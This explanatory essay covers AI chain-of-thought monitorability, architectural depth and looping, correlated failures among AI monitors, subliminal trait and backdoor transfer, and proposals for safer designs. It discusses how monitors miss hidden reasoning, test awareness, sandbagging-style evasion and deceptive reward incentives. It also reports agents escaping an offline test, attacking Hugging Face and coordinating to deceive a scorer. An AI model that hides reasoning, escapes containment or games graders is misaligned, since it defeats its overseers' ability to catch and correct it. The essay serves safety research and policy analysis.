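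Redwood uses a permissive version of the second approach. A step counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people can understand, and if developers haven't since added new symbols or made the model treat the tokens as another kind of data. Anyone who knows a company's plans can apply this rule before training starts, which makes it useful for deciding which models to build. The drawback is that ordinary training afterwards can't change the result, so if reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's depth by Redwood's measure would stay the same.

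The table shows how Redwood classifies the main alternatives.

| Design | What it carries forward besides text | Effect on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, and hybrids with DeltaNet layers | A running state | Moderate increase |
| Looped transformer | The vectors from one loop to the next | Multiplies the depth of the looped part by the number of loops |
| LLaDA and Dream (diffusion) | Nothing | No substantial increase |
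| DiffusionGemma | A matrix of numbers between steps | Large increase |
| Coconut, a method from Meta | The final vector, which returns to the first layer in place of a token | Multiplies depth by the number of unwritten steps |

A simple recurrent network can pass information through its running state at every token, so its longest chain grows in proportion to the length of the text. A million tokens could mean a million steps. Mamba is also recurrent, but its updates are simple enough to combine in pairs, like the additions above, so the same text adds a chain of about 20 rounds. DeltaNet layers have a similar shortcut, but it adds somewhat more depth. Kimi K3 uses DeltaNet layers and has a higher depth for its number of layers than a standard transformer, which Redwood considers "somewhat concerning".

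DiffusionGemma is a harder case because Google's researchers could translate most of its matrix into candidate words. Redwood still counts the matrix as unreadable, and expects such translation to become less effective as models get larger. Google's experiments are better evidence about the current DiffusionGemma than a general rule like Redwood's. But a regulator who has to judge a model before it is trained can't run such experiments, and would need something like Redwood's rule.

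The rule can also give the wrong result. Redwood Research says its measure is too high for DeepSeek-V4-Pro because the model contains a long chain of very small computations that contribute little to its reasoning.

### The GPT-6 Astra dispute

The argument became public on September 1, 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built its next model, GPT-6 Astra, with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) described the method as recurrent depth, or looping, in part of the model, and said it can make models considerably cheaper to run. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to use it because many business customers were complaining about the price of the best models.

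"Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model does in vectors instead of words. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler and Daniel Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI employees, also warned about it.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the level of cybersecurity ability that the company calls Critical, so being able to notice misbehaviour mattered more than before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline in monitorability since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, among the seven points the company considered most important.

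Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned against a race into unmonitorability, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Constantin also pointed out that Pachocki was an author of the 2025 position paper. So were Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published on September 6, Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. But OpenAI denied that the architecture was to blame. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author and then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to models becoming more intelligent rather than to "architecture changes".

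### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several changes that people often treat as one.

**Astra writes less.** In OpenAI's standard tests, a second model reads what Astra wrote or did and answers a question about it, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. OpenAI scores the monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = (share of real cases it catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

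A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In three test settings, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. It remained in two others, where Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that something else had influenced.

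**Astra can do more without written reasoning.** When OpenAI prevented the models from reasoning in text, Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. Tests by AISI suggested that the tasks it could manage this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long a person would need, which could mean going from three-minute tasks to half-hour ones. OpenAI has no plans to let customers turn the written reasoning off.

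**Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought.** OpenAI asked the models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can follow such instructions might also be able to leave evidence of misbehaviour out of its reasoning. Short chains of thought are easier to control, so OpenAI compared ones of similar length. In those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

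Other results were more reassuring. A monitor that saw only Astra's actions did better than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a sabotage test where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, nearly every attempt was caught by a sensitive monitor that could see everything Astra wrote and did. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so when a task still requires written reasoning, that reasoning should remain visible.

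Astra also seemed to misbehave less. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this difference could be due to Astra recognizing that it was being tested, since its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded those runs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. However, this check relies on the chain of thought to detect test awareness, and the chain of thought had become less informative.

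### Did the architecture cause the decline?

In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the increase in Astra's control over its chain of thought. This control grew during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. But that statement doesn't rule out that architecture contributed to Astra's ability to do more without writing out its reasoning, which is where looping would be most likely to help.

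OpenAI returned to the question in November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which examined four possible influences on monitorability: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. It measured how well a model can reason without a chain of thought and how well it can control its chain of thought when it has one. Neither outcome directly measures how often a monitor catches misbehaviour.

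They found that some architectural changes and lower perplexity in the base model improve reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and model-written data can increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI's earlier statement about control could therefore be right, and so could its critics' claim that a new architecture can reduce the need for written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

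Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token the probabilities p(1), p(2) and so on over N tokens, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(i) )

Suppose a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

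Lower perplexity plausibly reduces a model's need for written steps, because predicting the last line of a worked solution is easier if the model has already done some of the work internally. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that lower perplexity and less need for written steps are strongly correlated, and argues that looping can reduce that need further. A correlation across models is limited evidence of cause, though, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer and to have different training data.

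The timing makes Astra's case especially hard to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's published figures as showing little change in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. The exact pattern is uncertain because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period and used only a small sample of text. Astra therefore arrived when perplexity was improving quickly, and reportedly with a new architecture, so we can't tell from a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol how much each contributed.

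The two causes, more intelligent models and a new architecture, also overlap, because developers adopt new architectures partly to lower perplexity. In the SMELT experiments, looped models needed less training computation than conventional ones to reach the same result. If looping made Astra better at predicting text, and this made it better at reasoning without writing out its steps, then the two causes are partly the same.

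To find out how much of looping's effect comes from better prediction, researchers could train looped and ordinary models on the same data and compare how well they reason without writing their steps down. Matching the models on computation used would measure the full effect of looping, while matching them on perplexity would leave out the part that comes from better prediction. A company choosing an architecture should care about the full effect, since its monitors will face all of it.

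Redwood Research says the cause of Astra's decline is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Architecture probably contributed to Astra's greater ability without written reasoning, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. There is better evidence that training caused Astra's greater control.

Changes at one company also can't explain a decline across the industry. When UK AISI tests advanced models before release, it tracks several properties that make them monitorable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the decline as a general problem for oversight, not as a result of looping.

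### Can training make up for it?

If training can make a chain of thought less informative, it may also be able to make it more so. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. The reward uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

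information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty after reading the chain of thought

Suppose a response is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If reading the chain of thought lets someone predict the outcome with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the chain of thought provides about 0.53 bits of information about the response's safety. The method needs no monitor during training, which reduces the risk that a model learns to satisfy one particular monitor.

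Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped on models without this problem, where monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses. However, a change in training had caused the problem in all three of the original models. The method makes a model more likely to write down its reasoning but can't restore the need to do so, so a deeper model might still be able to do a harmful task without writing anything about it.

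### Is looping the problem, or total depth?

One view is that looping itself makes no difference to monitoring. A transformer with 120 different layers and one that runs 60 layers twice have about the same depth, so each can do about as many steps in a row without writing them down. On this view, a rule against loops would be a mistake, because it would ban the second model but allow the first, and would also allow an ordinary transformer with 300 layers.

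The opposing view is that looping a model is a much easier way to increase its depth than adding layers. More layers mean more weights to store and train, and developers have mostly preferred to give models more time to reason in text. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. Looping a whole model twice doubles its depth at once, an increase that Redwood Research estimates would take years in ordinary models. Looping can also be a first step towards designs like Coconut, where 1,000 reasoning steps that are not written out would multiply the depth by 1,000.

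Redwood accepts both points, and they are compatible. Total depth is the better thing to measure, but loops are a good reason to start measuring it. Looping has practical limits, since every loop takes computation. Nanbeige's developers gained little from more than two passes, and Ouro's scores fell when it ran many more loops than it had in training. These were small models, though, and a company with more resources might train a large model to use many loops well.

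Depth can't be the only measurement either. Pachocki and colleagues' result on perplexity suggests that a model can get better at unwritten reasoning without becoming any deeper. A developer could therefore keep depth constant for years while its monitors detected less of the model's reasoning. Direct tests of what a model can do without writing would reveal this, but they can only be run once the model exists.

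For the monitoring of reasoning, the risk is that companies will move away from the dominant design, whereas the usual worry is that they will keep using it after something safer becomes available. The ordinary transformer has a property that makes its reasoning easier to monitor. Nobody designed it to have this property, and companies can save money by giving it up. Calling a model a transformer doesn't guarantee the property, because the term also covers looped transformers, which lack it.

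## Does a shared design produce shared failures?

The monitors that read a model's reasoning are often language models themselves, built and trained in much the same way as the model they watch. If both have the same blind spot, the monitor will miss the mistakes that blind spot causes. A second monitor helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

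Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. In general, if each monitor misses a share p of the actions and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

share missed by both = p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means the two monitors' misses are unrelated, and 1 means they always miss the same actions. If each monitor misses 10% of actions and the correlation is 0.6, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064. Adding the second monitor reduces missed actions from 10% to 6.4%, though its owner may have expected 1%.

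Correlation between failures matters more as developers add safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

### Separate programs and identical ones

Software engineers hoped to get independent failures by having several teams write the same program and using the majority result. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this with 27 versions that programmers at two universities had written separately from one specification. Each version was very reliable on its own, but in 1,255 of a million tests at least two failed together, roughly ten times as often as expected if failures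 were independent. Although the programmers had shared no code, they had made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues worried about a simpler case, in which everyone runs the same program. Most personal computers used Microsoft Windows, so one flaw could expose nearly all of them to the same attack. They wrote that "the goal must be to break the monoculture" (quoted in Ward, *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*, 2003). According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, they wanted governments to intervene and Microsoft to publish certain specifications.

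Windows stayed dominant, but Microsoft added some variety within it. In 2006 the company announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to resist worms and viruses, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). The technique loads parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attack that relies on fixed addresses often fails. An attack that worked on one computer could therefore fail on another running the same system.

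Products built on one base model are like the Windows computers, because they share the component that contains the flaw. Transformers trained separately by different companies are more like Knight and Leveson's 27 programs.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used hundreds of models' published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

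| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random errors are a low bar, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But the agreement has practical effects. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. With a mixture of language models, the figure was around 20%. (Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job.)

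A majority vote among models doesn't remove errors that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models with the right answer were often outnumbered.

Measuring models in pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, the failures of every pair are uncorrelated, and the questions fall into four equally common types. If all three models fail on one type and a different single model fails on each of the others, all three fail together 25% of the time. If instead all three succeed on one type and a different pair fails on each of the others, they never all fail together.

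Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. A standard statistical model predicted 2.3%, based on the correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

### Are the questions just hard?

Two models can make correlated errors without having anything in common. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones wrong. Suppose also that the models' errors on any particular question are independent. Each model is wrong 25% of the time overall, and both are wrong on 10.25% of questions, compared with the 6.25% we would get by multiplying their overall error rates. This gives a correlation of about 0.21.

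Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data from both leaderboards using a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

However, the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method will classify the questions in that blind spot as hard and detect no remaining correlation between the models' errors. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with programs that predict people's incomes. When they analysed 40 programs of one type, the programs' errors looked unrelated. When they added other types of program, which tended to get different cases wrong, the correlation among the original 40 appeared. The researchers could not tell whether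 the language models on HELM have little in common or so much in common that the method can't detect it.

Even copies of one model may fail together mostly because some cases are hard. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested three copies of the same Claude model judging the same teammate. Depending on the model used, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Differences in difficulty between cases would, on their own, have made shared errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as frequent as independent errors would.

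When a company relies on two monitors and both miss the same dangerous actions, the cause matters for deciding what to do, although it doesn't change how many actions get past both. If the missed actions are simply hard to recognise, replacing one of the transformers with another architecture may not help.

### AI judges and monitors

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when one model grades another. They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because two models are both accurate. Theirs, called CAPA, is

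similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. Independent models would both be right 49% of the time and give the same wrong answer 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), so they would agree 52% of the time. If they agree 76% of the time instead, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

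Nine models then judged written answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

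Kim and colleagues describe how a model used as a judge overrates models that make the same mistakes it does, because it marks their shared wrong answers as correct. Choosing a judge from a different company only partly solves the problem.

These experiments tested knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about monitors that look for sabotage or deception. A monitor that answers a geography question incorrectly might still detect another model deleting its logs. But the results are a good reason not to assume that two monitors are independent just because they have different names.

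### Subliminal learning

Models can also acquire traits from each other through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes starts to say cats are its favourite animal, although cats never appear in the training data.

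Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Their explanation is that two models with the same starting weights respond similarly to training. When the student learns to copy the teacher's numbers, its weights move towards the teacher's, so it can also pick up the teacher's other traits.

Later experiments showed weaker transfer between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained two student models on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent.

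In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) changed one shared property of the teacher and student at a time. They counted a transfer as clear if the student's preference for the chosen animal was stronger than those of all the comparison students, whose teachers had no such preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median increase in those runs |
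|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Pythia and OLMo are both transformers that differ in their details, so the last row of the table doesn't test a move away from the transformer. Among the Pythia models, sharing starting weights mattered much more than sharing an architecture, since every Pythia pair had the same architecture.

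Small models are commonly trained from large ones by distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, however, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and a shared base model gave no consistent advantage. Distillation could therefore spread a trait between model families.

Most of these experiments used small models and harmless preferences. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have passed on backdoors, which are hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour. A company that trains on another model's output can't rule out such a trait by searching the data for mentions of it.

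### What causes the correlation?

The clearest cause of shared failures is a shared base model, but models from different families also have strongly correlated errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images and found an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. By one measure, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. For language models, Chen found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

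So most of the correlation must come from something the families share. Besides the difficulty of the questions, the main candidates are similar training text, similar later training and the transformer itself. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It suggests all three factors as explanations but did not separate their effects.

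Rising accuracy also contributes to shared errors. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the HELM data, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 14 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added only 2 points. Accurate models may make fewer random errors, so those that remain would mainly reflect misconceptions common in their training text.

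Later training may also make models more similar. The link between capability and similarity was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because their developers had used similar examples. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a review of research on why models write such similar text, reports that researchers most often attribute the similarity to this stage of training.

Kim and colleagues also list architecture as a cause. On the Hugging Face data, two models with the same architecture agreed on their errors 7.6 points more often. But "architecture" here means the software class that runs the model, such as Llama's or Qwen2's. Nearly all the models are transformers, and many in the Qwen2 class are adaptations of the same few Qwen models. Shared base models therefore explain part of the 7.6-point difference, and we can learn little from it about transformers as a whole.

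To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to change only the architecture. Goel and colleagues came closest to this with two models from the Falcon family, a transformer and an attention-free Mamba model. They used the CAPA measure to compare both with transformers from other companies.

| Pair | Base versions | Instruction-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
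| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Among the base versions, the two Falcon models were the most alike despite their different architectures. Goel and colleagues take this as a sign that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. But Falcon Mamba was less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the Falcon transformer was, as we would expect if architecture did matter.

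Neither reading is secure, because the instruction-trained Falcon transformer was also more accurate than its Mamba counterpart (41% against 34% in Kim and colleagues' data), and more accurate models tend to agree more. A better test would compare, question by question, the wrong answers of the transformer, Mamba and hybrid models that Waleffe and colleagues trained on identical data in 2024.

Some failures depend on the architecture, such as the attack designed for diffusion models and the loss of refusals when looped models run fewer loops. Some attacks also transfer between separately trained models. Architecture probably contributes to a few specific weaknesses, while shared data and training probably explain more of the ordinary mistakes. If so, replacing the transformer would remove some shared failures but leave many others.

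### When correlation helps

Correlation also makes finding a fault more useful. In the example with two monitors, if one misses an action, the chance that the other misses it too is 6.4% ÷ 10% = 64%, compared with 10% if they were independent. Similarly, a developer who hears about a fault in a competitor's model has more reason to look for it in its own if the two models tend to fail together. EDF used the cracks found at Civaux to decide where else to look in its reactors.

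A fix for a shared fault doesn't always spread as easily as a warning about it. Correcting a base model can fix everything built on it, but if two companies' models have the same fault because they were trained on the same web pages, each company has to retrain its own.

The first failure is also a useful warning only if somebody notices it before serious harm occurs, which is less likely if the monitors share the fault. Correlation is therefore most useful when testers can easily find the fault, and most dangerous when the usual tests and monitors all miss it.

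### What diversity could a standard require?

A rule requiring some share of AI models to use designs other than the transformer would be hard to justify with this evidence. It could be expensive, and a model with another design, such as Mamba, might still make most of the same mistakes if it were trained on the same data.

A more useful rule would require companies to disclose which base model they started from and which other models produced their training data. Company names are a poor guide to whether models are related. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking a Google model to one from the company Writer, but found that when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. A hospital that bought both as a precaution against errors would have gained almost no protection.

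A standard for safeguards could measure the share of dangerous actions that get past all of them together. This may favour a monitor that misses more by itself. Suppose a company's first monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions, and the company can add either a similar one that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.6 between their misses, or one that misses 20% but whose misses are unrelated to the first's. Adding the similar monitor would let 6.4% of dangerous actions past both, compared with 2% for the unrelated one. But each extra monitor also adds false alarms, so the standard would have to limit those as well.

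*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring directly how correlated the models' failures are, and repeating the measurement after every update. It cites an experiment in which combining different models made failures less correlated, but improved reliability by less than half of what independence would predict. Developers may also be able to train accurate models that are less often wrong together, using a method proposed in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026).

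Using different kinds of safeguard may help more than using different models. Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour. Training on human ratings was vulnerable to five of these conditions, and training on another model's ratings to six, including the same five. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, was vulnerable to only two. These are theoretical judgements that experiments could overturn, but they suggest that a company gains little by combining two methods that depend on ratings.

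No standard could demand proof that safeguards are fully independent. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail. If two monitors never miss the same dangerous action in n tests, we can be 95% confident only that the share of such actions missed by both is below about 3/n. A company could support a claim of one in a thousand with about 3,000 realistic examples of dangerous behaviour, but it would need about three million to support a claim of one in a million.

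## Is the transformer harder to align than its alternatives?

Mixing architectures would remove only some shared failures. A stronger reason to move away from the transformer would be that another design is easier to align. Several researchers have proposed designs they consider safer, but they disagree about what makes an AI system dangerous, and some think language models are the safe option.

"Easier to align" can mean that a model needs less training to behave well, that its good behaviour holds up better in new situations, or that people can check it more easily. A design could do well on one of these and badly on another.

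### Agents that plan in plain language

In 2023, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that AI systems built around language models are much safer than earlier kinds of AI. They define a language agent as a language model plus files of ordinary sentences that record the agent's observations, goals and plans. A program sends the relevant sentences to the model, asks for a plan and saves the answer. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes. By evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

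They contrast this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more of a numerical reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. In another, an agent learned to use keys to open chests where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting ones it didn't need. Anyone can read a language agent's plan. The agent should also avoid both mistakes, because its owner can tell it in English to put the red bricks on the blue ones, and it has learned from human writing that spare keys are useless.

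Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate how much this reduces the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an agent that can pursue complex long-term plans with a wide range of goals. They start from probabilities that Joseph Carlsmith published in 2021, each conditional on the claims above it being true.

| Claim | Carlsmith | With a large reduction | With a smaller reduction |
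|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet situations that make them seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The larger reduction makes catastrophe 200 times less likely, and the smaller one about five times. Both figures are judgements rather than measurements, and the estimated risk depends heavily on which one is assumed.

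One worry is that the language model inside the agent might have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model its answers are steering an agent, and that it has no information about how the agent works. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could follow a long-term plan only by writing notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. A commenter on the online version of their argument was less confident. An earlier, somewhat similar proposal by Paul Christiano also had to deal with attacks on the base model, and his solutions required a lot of resources.

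The reply was reasonable for the agents of 2023, but it no longer describes most agents. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to act as agents, so a model can learn a lot about its own situation, and badly chosen rewards are a problem again. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from an offline cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Although these were language agents with instructions in plain text, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

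The plans that models write out are also less complete than they were. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Very little of this argument is about the transformer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call the language agent an architecture, but they mean the program around the model, and a hybrid or a Mamba model could do the same job inside it. Their example of a less safe approach is Gato, also a transformer, which learned to play games and handle text and images without forming plans in sentences. The safety benefit they describe comes from learning from human text and storing plans where people can read them. Anthropic has a similar theory of why AI assistants behave as if they were human, and also attributes this to training.

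### Brain-like AI

evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, worries about a different kind of system altogether. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as being on a continuous path to superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to come from what he calls "brain-like AGI" instead.

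Shapira says in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* that the design Byrnes fears is based on actor-critic reinforcement learning. Such a system has a reward function that scores what happens, a critic that learns to predict future reward, and an actor that learns to choose whatever the critic rates highly.

A made-up example shows how this could lead to deception. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 5 for honestly admitting a mistake, 8 for hiding it successfully and −10 if someone catches it hiding one. If p is the chance of being caught, hiding the mistake is worth on average

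8(1 − p) − 10p = 8 − 18p

This is more than 5 whenever p is less than 1/6, so the critic would learn to favour hiding mistakes when people are unlikely to notice, although the designers meant to teach honesty. A larger penalty would lower the threshold but not remove it.

A language model pretrained on human text learns to write what a person would write next, whether or not doing so benefits the model, so it can pick up ordinary human decency without anyone having to define it in a reward function. A system that learned mainly from rewards would lack this starting point. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that the AI he expects will be "egregiously misaligned and scheming" unless there is a conceptual breakthrough first.

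Language models have kept improving since he wrote this, so the plateau he expects hasn't arrived. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* also objects that developers could mix imitation into almost any design, which would make the change more gradual. Human brains imitate less than language models do, but a brain-like system might perform better with a huge amount of imitation. Imitation might also give the system some human habits, though later training on rewards could weaken them.

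Byrnes's fear is mostly about training, specifically whether a system's goals come from imitation or from reward. A transformer that got most of its abilities from reinforcement learning would have some of the same problems. *Foom & Doom 2* says that many reasons for optimism about current language models have become "less and less applicable over time".

A brain keeps learning as it works, while the weights of a released language model usually stay fixed. This difference would matter a lot to a regulator however the system was trained, because test results from before release could soon be out of date for a brain-like system that changed its own weights every day. Interpretability tools that worked on Mamba and on hybrids would not necessarily work on such a system, since those models, like transformers, learned from text and kept a residual stream. All this is theoretical, because nobody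 has built brain-like AGI.

### Designs that aim for guarantees

Another group of researchers wants safety to depend less on what a neural network happens to learn. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a system with three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable.
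- A verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For an insulin pump, for example, the world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to food and insulin. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day to be below one in a million. An AI would propose a program to control the pump's dosing, and the verifier would check a proof that the program keeps the risk below this limit.

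The proof says nothing about what happens if the equations are wrong. If it shows that the risk is at most ε when the world model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong in some important way is δ, then

total risk ≤ ε + δ

With ε at one in a million and δ at 1%, we can be sure only that the risk is below about 1%. A better proof would hardly lower that bound. Doctors can keep improving the equations for an insulin pump, but for a chatbot that advises millions of people, the world model would have to predict how those people react, and the specification would have to define harm.

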